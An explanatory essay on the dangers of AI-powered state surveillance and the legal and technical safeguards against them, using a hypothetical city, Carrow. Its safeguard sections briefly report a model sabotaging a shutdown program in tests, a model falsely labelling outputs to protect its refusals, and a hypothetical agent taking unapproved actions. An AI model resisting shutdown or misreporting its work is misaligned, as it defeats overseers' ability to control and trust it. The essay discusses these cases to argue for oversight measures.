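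Cameras may help more with solving crimes than with preventing them. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice reports that an evaluation on Australia's Gold Coast found CCTV helped detect violent offences but did not prevent any type of crime. Matthew Ashby's *The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool* (2017) examined about 250,000 crimes on Britain's railways. Investigators had video in 45 per cent of cases and found it useful in 29 per cent. Most types of crime were more likely to be solved when useful video was available, though railways have far more cameras than most places. Catching violent offenders matters to victims even if the number of assaults stays the same, and video can also clear innocent people.

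*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Johnson and colleagues, 2024) links cities' adoption of AI face recognition to lower rates of murder and other serious violence. Cities that adopt it may also change their policing in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

In 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent American agency, published reports on what two NSA programmes had achieved against terrorism. The first collected records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which this had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The second, Section 702, starts from particular foreign targets. It had provided the first lead to unknown plots or operatives in about 30 of the cases the board reviewed. Language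 models might now get more out of bulk records, but supporters of bulk collection would have to show that.

### Bostrom's argument for near-total monitoring

A 13 per cent reduction in crime would not justify watching everyone all the time, but preventing the destruction of civilisation might. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers this danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, because they require materials that are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

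His argument for surveillance goes roughly like this:

1. A future invention might let one person kill millions using ordinary materials.
2. A few people would use it even at great cost to themselves.
3. Censorship, controls on materials and the threat of punishment would not stop them all.
4. The state could stop them only by monitoring everyone closely enough to interrupt their preparations.
5. Such a system takes years to build, while the warning might come only days ahead.
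6. This is a reason to build the system in advance.

Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million might be willing to do this, or at least 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. If the police stopped 99 per cent of them, at least 80 would still succeed, and each might destroy a city. Ordinary policing is nowhere near reliable enough to prevent this. Bostrom therefore imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings and pass anything suspicious to an officer. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Carrow would pay $140 million a year, about 22 times the cost of having AI analyse its street cameras at Patel's price.

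Bostrom does not conclude that governments should build a mass surveillance system. He calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question and says that the less likely it is to be true, the weaker the case for surveillance. He also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that even an unused system risks "turnkey totalitarianism".

The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects that surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient. Vaccines or protective equipment might stop an engineered pandemic, and a state that could see everything might still fail to act. A commenter replies that a black ball is by definition something such defences can't handle. That is correct, but the dispute then becomes how likely such an invention is, which nobody knows. For biological weapons, Bostrom himself suggests narrower measures, such as checking the staff of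 certain laboratories and letting only a few closely monitored companies make DNA, which would mean watching thousands of people instead of billions.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. But if a single person could cause one, safety would require that nobody wanted to, and Bostrom estimates that halving the number of willing people might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

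In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that the number of people willing to destroy the world is not fixed, because totalitarian rule may itself create more of them. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence, and even if the effect is real, the argument for surveillance might still hold. If total monitoring doubled the number of willing attackers to 16,000 but stopped 99.9 per cent of them, 16 would succeed, far fewer than under ordinary policing. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones, which could also show whether the monitoring is needed.

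False positives are a more serious practical problem. If there were 8,000 plotters among eight billion people, software that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the population would flag 80 million innocent people, or about 10,000 for each plotter. Bostrom suggests that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might accept jailing 100 innocent people for each real plotter, which would mean jailing 800,000. The officers who review alerts would also have to be trustworthy, since one who shared the plotters' aims could ignore a warning about a real plot.

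The argument therefore depends on a danger that may never appear. It supports only the power to prevent acts that almost everyone condemns, so it does not justify Carrow scoring people for attending marches.

### "Nothing to hide"

Many people say they don't mind surveillance because they have nothing to hide. In *"I've Got Nothing to Hide" and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy* (2007), the legal scholar Daniel Solove gives a stronger form of this argument, which holds that few officials will ever see most people's information, little of it is embarrassing, and stopping terrorists is very important, so the small loss of privacy is worth it. The argument has correctly predicted Ilse's experience for 20 years.

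Solove replies that the argument wrongly treats privacy as hiding something bad. Ilse may also want to know what is in her file, correct it, and stop the department from using it for a new purpose, but she can't do any of these things, whatever the file contains.

People under surveillance don't decide what counts as something to hide. Before the Second World War, Dutch population registers recorded each resident's religion, which seemed harmless. The German occupiers used the registers to find Jews, and they and their collaborators murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands. Laws can also become more lenient. Sex between men was a crime in England until 1967, and the campaign to change the law depended partly on men who had been breaking it. Perfect enforcement would have put many of them in prison before they could persuade anyone.

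Even people with nothing to hide benefit from other people's privacy. For example, someone who never leaks a document may still read newspapers that rely on sources who do.

### Who bears the cost

Surveillance rarely affects everyone equally, even when the software makes no mistakes, because operators choose where to put cameras, whose data to collect and whom to put on a list. Russia monitors foreigners at almost every step of their stay, and Xinjiang's platform was aimed mainly at Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Software errors can make the burden more unequal, as when the British face search wrongly returned Black faces far more often than white ones.

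After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the New York police sent plainclothes officers to record where Muslims ate, shopped and prayed. The head of the department's intelligence division testified in 2012 that this work had not produced a single lead during his six years there. *Mapping Muslims* (2013), a report by three civil rights groups, describes people who stopped going to their mosque or discussing politics. The groups opposed the programme and relied on interviews, so the report can't show how common this was. But these people lost some of their freedom to worship and speak, and the police testimony offers no evidence that the programme made anyone safer.

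Migrants who are found may be deported, and the fear of deportation can spread to citizens. In *Fear and the Safety Net* (2018), Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang studied Secure Communities, an American programme that checked the fingerprints of everyone the local police arrested against immigration records. Counties joined at different times, so the researchers could compare them. Where the programme had started, Hispanic citizens became less likely to claim food stamps or sign up for health insurance, even though the government could not deport them. Alsan and Yang think these citizens feared exposing relatives or friends. ICE's use of health data to find addresses gives people more reason to fear this.

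Surveillance harms dissidents differently because they are few and their work depends on contact with others. A journalist whose sources stop calling for fear of being watched can't do the job, even if the police never speak to either of them. Readers then never learn what those sources would have revealed.

The benefits are unequal too. Poor neighbourhoods often suffer the most crime, and many of their residents want cameras. A camera that a street's residents asked for and can have removed differs from one that the police install to watch them. A citywide vote does not show that the people being watched agree, because most of Carrow's residents could approve the scoring system knowing that the patrols will probably visit someone else.

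## Which laws and safeguards answer which danger

Few measures work against all three dangers, and some reduce one danger but make another worse. A judge can order Carrow's security department to stop reading Ilse's messages, but a foreign intelligence service that has broken into the system will ignore the order. Encryption would shut out both the department and the foreign service, but it would also shut out a detective who has a good reason to read a suspect's messages.

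| Measure | Operator uses the system against the public | Someone else takes it over | It acts on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrants and legal bans | Strong where courts are independent | Weak | Weak |
| Keeping less data | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Splitting databases | Weak if one government controls every part | Strong | Partial |
| End-to-end encryption | Strong, for messages only | Strong, for messages only | Strong, for messages only |
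| Tamper-evident logs | Partial, after the event | Partial, after the event | Partial, after the event |
| Human approval | Weak | Partial | Strong if the check is real |
| Independent testing | Weak | Partial | Partial |
| Off switch | Weak | Partial | Strong |
| AI that declines unlawful orders | Partial | Partial | Weak |

### Phone locations and plate readers in American courts

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so police usually need a warrant from a judge. For decades it gave little protection to records that companies hold. In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that people who give information to a bank or a phone company can't object when the company passes it to the police.

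*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for phone location records. Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained a suspect's records from his phone company without a warrant. The Court held that seven days of records were enough to require one. A phone goes almost everywhere its owner goes, and because phone companies keep records on everyone, police can look back at the movements of people they did not suspect at the time.

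The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned much shorter periods. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000, and police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on the phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. Google found 19 users within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. It then gave officers two hours of movements for nine of them, and later the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

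By six votes to three, the Court rejected the government's argument that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. Officers can choose any two hours from a record of all a person's movements, so taking a short extract does little to limit their power.

The ruling probably won't help Chatrie himself. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a faulty warrant. The Court also did not decide whether this warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought it gave officers too much discretion. She noted that they first asked for details of all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

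If Carrow were an American city, its feed of every resident's phone location would almost certainly be unconstitutional, since no judge could find good reason to search a million people. But *Chatrie* did not decide whether an agency needs a warrant to buy the same records. A warrant rule also doesn't make a phone company's database harder to hack.

Judges disagree about whether the same reasoning covers plate readers. In January 2026 a federal judge found that the 176 Flock cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, did not violate people's rights but warned that they might in future, according to WHRO's *A federal judge ruled Norfolk’s Flock surveillance cameras don’t invade people’s privacy* (2026). The judge reasoned that the cameras did not capture anyone's movements in full. In its *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), the Policing Project asks an appeals court to treat the programme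 as a search because of how much the technology can do.

A sheriff's deputy searched Flock's national database for Melisa Kyle's car, mainly because it had a California number plate, and found more than 50 sightings across several states in a month. He stopped her, questioned her about her travels and found methamphetamine in the car. In October a federal judge in Oklahoma, Sara Hill, threw out the evidence, citing *Chatrie* repeatedly (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*). Until then, courts had consistently allowed such searches.

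An Alabama judge, Bill Lewis, rejected Hill's reasoning in November. He held that a plate reader gives only a snapshot of a car on a public road and that he could not speculate about what Flock might become (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*).

Lewis is right that the data are sparse. Google commonly recorded a user's position 720 times a day, while the deputy found fewer than two sightings a day of Kyle's car. But those were enough for him to question her about a month of travel, and more cameras would produce more sightings. None of these three rulings binds other courts, so the Norfolk appeal could matter more than any of them.

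More than 80 cities have cancelled plate-reader contracts or declined to renew them without waiting for the courts, according to Tokson (2026), *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*. Cancelling a contract works against all three dangers, but the city loses any help the cameras would have given in solving crimes.

### Section 702 and purchased data

Congress has had less success than the courts in setting limits. Section 702, the law behind the NSA's interception of foreigners' messages, expired on 12 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that collection can continue under an approval the surveillance court gave in March, which one advocacy group calculates will last until 17 March 2027.

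The House voted 235–191 in April to extend Section 702 until 2029, with monthly reviews of the FBI's searches for Americans and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules. In June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the bill. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports both votes and the Director of National Intelligence's testimony that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection but that companies might stop cooperating. Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). In mid-November it was still unclear whether negotiators would add the renewal to the annual defence bill.

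The main dispute is over whether officials should need a warrant to search the intercepted messages for information about an American. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* reports that a federal court in New York was the first to require one, in a case now on appeal. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI needs none to get a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority.

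The comparison with tax returns is weak. Taxpayers know they are giving their returns to the government. But the NSA is allowed to intercept an American's message without a warrant only because the person at the other end is a foreigner abroad, and that gives the FBI no reason to suspect the American.

Supporters have a better argument from results. A former NSA lawyer told Congress that the government credits Section 702 with helping to disrupt terrorist attacks and trace the Chinese origins of fentanyl ingredients, according to NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026). But under a warrant rule, the government could still collect foreigners' messages. The FBI's reported searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, or about 20 a day, which judges could probably handle. The harder problem is that the FBI may not have enough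 evidence to get a warrant early in an investigation.

Although the total fell, *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702* (Tuccille, 2026) cites a "dramatic spike" in searches involving journalists and political and religious organisations.

Even a warrant rule might not cover some AI searches. The New York court's rule applies when a search uses a term that identifies an American, but a language model can find Americans without such a term. To cover these searches, Congress would have to require a warrant before the model reveals or analyses an American's messages, however the analyst worded the question. No version of the rule now under discussion would protect foreigners.

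In 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bill on purchased data. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026), EFF's testimony to a House committee, urged Congress to enact it. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) supports two broader bills, either of which would restrict both data purchases and searches of Section 702 data. In November more than 25 civil society groups were still asking Congress to act on both.

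A ban on purchases would stop an American agency from assembling location histories this way. Brokers would still collect the data, though, and a foreign intelligence service could steal it or buy it through a front company. A law that limited what brokers may collect would help against both, but it would also affect the many companies that rely on the data for advertising.

### Europe, Britain and China

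The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited police from using live biometric identification, such as face recognition on street cameras, in places open to the public. It makes three exceptions:

- searching for particular missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a real threat of a terrorist attack;
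- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A member state has to pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance, although in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, police must stop and delete the data. Police may not rely on the match alone to make a decision that harms someone's legal position.

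The Act also bans predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of them. Carrow's nightly score would probably break this rule, since it rates a million people whom nobody has connected to any offence. But the Act doesn't apply to systems that a state uses exclusively for national security, and a government may describe much of its surveillance that way. The Act's rules for searching recorded footage are also less strict than those for live identification, so police who can't scan a crowd during a march may be able to search the video the next day.

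The exceptions create a further difficulty because the equipment has to be installed before it is needed. A city can't use cameras and matching software to search for an abducted child unless they are already in place. The equipment is therefore there even when no one may lawfully use it, and an intruder could use it without a court's permission.

In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU and covers Britain, ruled on surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden had revealed. It held that a state may intercept messages in bulk but needs safeguards at every stage. It found that Britain had violated the right to privacy, partly because a minister rather than an independent body had approved the interception, and partly because officials could search for a named person without prior internal approval.

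The judges also considered surveillance intrusive from the moment the state intercepts a message, and increasingly so as software filters the material, analysts read it and agencies keep or share it. This view contradicts Posner's position but still treats an unread file as less intrusive than one that someone reads.

*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) concerned a man who travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him online, apparently identified him by face recognition, and arrested him in the metro a few days later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of his one-man protest. The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression, and awarded him €9,800. But Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022 and passed a law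 against carrying out the court's new judgments, so the ruling gave Muscovites no protection from the city's cameras.

Britain's courts have set conditions for live face recognition case by case. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, because the rules left individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to put the cameras. The court also found that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. It did not ban the technology, and forces kept using it under more detailed policies. In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a law specifically for face recognition, because police had been relying on a mix of general policing powers and data protection, equality and human rights law.

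China's face recognition rules, in force since June 2025, set strict limits on companies. A business needs a specific purpose and usually the person's consent, and it must offer another way to prove identity if one exists. It must also register with the authorities once it holds face data on 100,000 people. But the rules allow face recognition cameras in public places when they are necessary for public security, and the police largely decide what that covers. Separate regulations require operators of public security cameras to keep the video for at least 30 days. The face recognition rules may protect shoppers from intrusive businesses, but they don't limit the kind of surveillance that set off an alarm when Alim entered a mall in Xinjiang.

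### Keeping less and splitting the rest

A good design can make some abuses impossible, so that preventing them doesn't depend on someone enforcing a law. Google used to store its users' location history on its servers. Police began requesting it with geofence warrants in 2016, and by 2020 Google was receiving more than 11,000 a year. In July 2025 the company moved the data to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. Justice Samuel Alito cited this as a reason the Supreme Court should not have taken Chatrie's case.

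Google's change protects its users from the government and from anyone who hacks Google's servers, and an AI agent with access to those servers would find nothing to misuse. Investigators lose a way to find a robber when they have no suspect, though they can still seize the phone of a suspect they have already identified.

A shorter retention period is a milder version of the same idea. Lyons-Weiler reports in *How to Defeat the Emergence of the Surveillance State* that in August 2026 Flock recommended keeping plate records for seven days by default instead of 30, and said officers would have to enter a case code for each search. With seven days of records, the Oklahoma deputy would have found about 12 sightings of Kyle's car instead of more than 50, if they were spread evenly. But existing customers can keep their longer periods, so the police forces that most want old records don't have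 to give them up.

Deleting data can make oversight harder. British police forces delete unmatched faces within seconds, which protects passers-by but leaves auditors no footage to check for people the software missed. Auditors have to run separate tests with volunteers.

An operator that keeps data can split them among separate bodies. Carrow could leave phone locations with the phone companies, messages with another agency and the list linking phone numbers to names with a court. A thief who broke into one database would not get the combined data. If each of the three bodies had an independent 10 per cent chance of a break-in each year, the chance of all three having one in the same year would be 0.1 per cent. That figure would not hold if all three used the same supplier, because the chances would no longer be independent.

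Engineers can also split the key that unlocks a database. Suppose the key is the number 42. They draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at 42, such as y = 42 + 7x, and give one point on it to each of three officials:

- the police chief gets (1, 49);
- a judge gets (2, 56);
- an auditor gets (3, 63).

Any two officials can draw the line through their points and read the key where it crosses the axis, but one official alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use the same principle with very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.

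This slows every search because two officials have to agree to it. It would also stop Carrow from scoring everyone each night, unless the department left the database unlocked for the software. In that case, an intruder could use it too. Splitting offers little protection from a government that controls all the officials who hold the pieces.

### Encrypting messages from end to end

With end-to-end encryption, a message is readable only on the sender's and recipient's devices. The company that carries it has no key, so it has nothing readable to give to a court, a hacker or an AI agent. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that when a grand jury demanded data on a Signal user in October 2026, the company could provide only the dates when the account was created and last connected. Photos, email and phone backups are often less secure because many providers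 keep the keys to them.

This safeguard is less convenient for users, since someone who loses their password and device may lose their messages too. The drawback for the operator is much greater, because it can't read a real plotter's messages even with a warrant, unless it seizes or hacks one of the phones. Hacking phones one at a time is expensive, which pushes the police back towards targeted surveillance. That benefits Ilse but hinders a detective who has only hours to stop an attack.

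Encryption doesn't hide where a phone is, and the provider may still know whom the phone's owner contacts, so Carrow could still work out who attends a meeting every Tuesday. A government could also require phones to scan messages before encrypting them, as some officials have proposed to find images of child abuse. That would give the state access to the contents again and give intruders a new entry point on every phone.

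### Logs, approval and testing

If nobody records how officials use a system, a court has little to examine after an abuse. An ordinary log can be edited by an administrator who has something to hide. A tamper-evident log prevents this from going unnoticed by giving each entry a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the entry and the previous fingerprint together:

fingerprint(n) = H(entry(n), fingerprint(n − 1))

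A hash function can reveal tampering with the surveillance system's search log. It turns each entry into a short code, called a fingerprint, that changes completely if even one letter of the input changes. Each fingerprint is calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so if an official alters yesterday's search for his ex-wife, every later fingerprint stops matching. He could recalculate them all, so the operator should send the latest one every hour to an outside body, such as a court, where he can't change the copy.

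Such a log shows whether entries were changed, but not whether an entry was false or missing to begin with. The Athens phone tappers used a program that bypassed the logs. A log also doesn't help unless someone reads it. The police chief in Sedgwick was able to make 228 searches even though they were recorded. The operator of an AI agent would have to record each of the agent's steps, including the evidence the agent examined, which requires much more storage than a list of alerts.

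A central log also creates a new target for hackers because it shows whom the state has been investigating. Salt Typhoon's hackers apparently found that kind of list valuable. Splitting the log among agencies would reduce the risk but make it harder for an auditor to find an officer who misuses several databases. A reasonable compromise is to encrypt the log, split its key between the operator and the auditor, and send only the fingerprints outside.

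Logs help after a harmful action, whereas human approval is supposed to prevent one. Reviewers often miss a system's errors, especially when they are rushed, but a more careful check takes much longer. Suppose Carrow's sergeant spent ten minutes on each alert instead of 72 seconds, to check the original messages and make a phone call. The 400 alerts in a shift would then take nearly 67 hours, and the department would need nine sergeants instead of one.

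This effort would catch many forged records and many of the agent's unapproved steps. It would do little to stop an operator's own abuse, because the department chooses the sergeants and can tell them whom to visit. To prevent that abuse, the person who approves an action has to answer to someone other than the department, as a judge does.

Independent testing can find biased software and weak passwords before they hurt anyone, but rare failures are hard to rule out. If Carrow wants to be 95 per cent confident that its agent takes an unapproved step in fewer than one case in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 cases without an unapproved step, because (1 − 0.00001)^300,000 is roughly 0.05. At 1,000 cases a night, that takes 300 nights. Testers might have to start again after any update to the model, and even a completed test could miss a hidden trigger.

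Secrecy makes testing even harder. Guariglia points out that independent auditors and people who sue often cannot see intelligence agencies' training data and methods. The future of the American privacy board that examined the NSA's programmes has been uncertain since the Trump administration dismissed its Democratic members, who are challenging their dismissal in court. According to Tuccille, the FBI has identified 39,650 pages that may concern breaches of the Section 702 safeguards and planned to release the first 128 in August. Agencies have a legitimate worry that a tester with full access could leak secrets, but if they allow no outside testers, the public has to trust the results the agencies report.

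### A way to switch the system off

An off switch is most useful when the system acts on its own. If Carrow's agent started blocking phones to clear its backlog, staff could cut its connection to the phone network within seconds and leave the cameras running. The switch should be separate from any software the agent can change. In tests that Palisade Research published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a program meant to shut it down, including in seven of the 100 runs where it was told to allow the shutdown. Newer models may behave better, but a separate switch is still worth having because it is inexpensive.

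Switching off the agent doesn't undo what it has already done. For example, a block it placed on a nurse's phone could remain in the phone company's computers. Carrow could avoid this by making every block expire after an hour unless a named official renews it. If the system failed, people's phone service would then return automatically.

The main drawback of an off switch is that the city has to be able to manage without the system. If Carrow has dismissed the detectives who knew how to work without it, switching it off could leave victims without help, so officials will hesitate to do it. Regular practice days would maintain those skills but would need extra staff. An off switch also gives intruders a simple way to cut off the police's camera access, so Carrow might require two officials to turn off the cameras but only one to stop the automatic blocks.

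A shutdown switch is nearly useless against deliberate abuse if only the operator can use it. A court or city council could have the power to order a shutdown, but it would need its own engineers to check that the system had really stopped.

### AI that declines unlawful orders

Companies can restrict their AI by contract or by training it to refuse. A customer that dislikes a contract can turn to a competitor, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. Contracts also protect only the people the company meant to protect. Scott cites a *New Yorker* story suggesting that Anthropic accepted the use of its models on Section 702 data, which includes Americans' messages.

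A model trained to refuse certain orders keeps that training even on a closed network that the supplier can't monitor. If an official ordered Carrow's agent to raise the scores of everyone who attends opposition rallies, the agent could refuse and say why. It could also refuse if the order came from an intruder who had stolen the official's password. This training is less useful when the agent acts on its own, because an agent that doesn't recognise that it is exceeding its orders has no reason to stop.

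Critics object that private firms should not set public policy. Voters can't remove the people who train an AI model, and a refusal built into a widely used model could block a policy that a legislature has approved. EFF would rather have Congress write the limits.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI agents refuse to break the law, even when the government orders them to. The limits would come from legislatures and courts instead of a company's own values. Human officials already have a similar duty, and some have refused unlawful orders at critical moments. Replacing them with software that always obeys would remove this safeguard without any legislature having decided to abolish it.

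That answers much of the objection when the law is clear, but often it isn't. If the Oklahoma deputy asked an agent for a month of Kyle's movements, the agent would have to refuse under Hill's reasoning and comply under Lewis's. A company that chose between them would still be making policy.

Courts could take back some of the judgement about which searches to allow. A judge could attach to each warrant a digital signature that only the court's secret key can produce, and ordinary software could refuse any search that lacks a signed warrant. Neither the AI model nor its maker would then have to interpret the Constitution. Police would need an exception for emergencies, which they could overuse, and anyone who stole the court's key could forge warrants.

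Training a model to judge its operator's orders creates a risk that it will do more than refuse them. In tests, Claude Mythos Preview gave false labels to protect refusals it apparently favoured. An agent should therefore refuse openly, record the order and leave the next step to a person.

A government that trains its own model can choose not to train it to refuse requests. Even a model that always obeys the law offers no protection where the law permits the abuse. In China, for example, a law-following model would have little reason to decline a search that the police described as necessary for public security.
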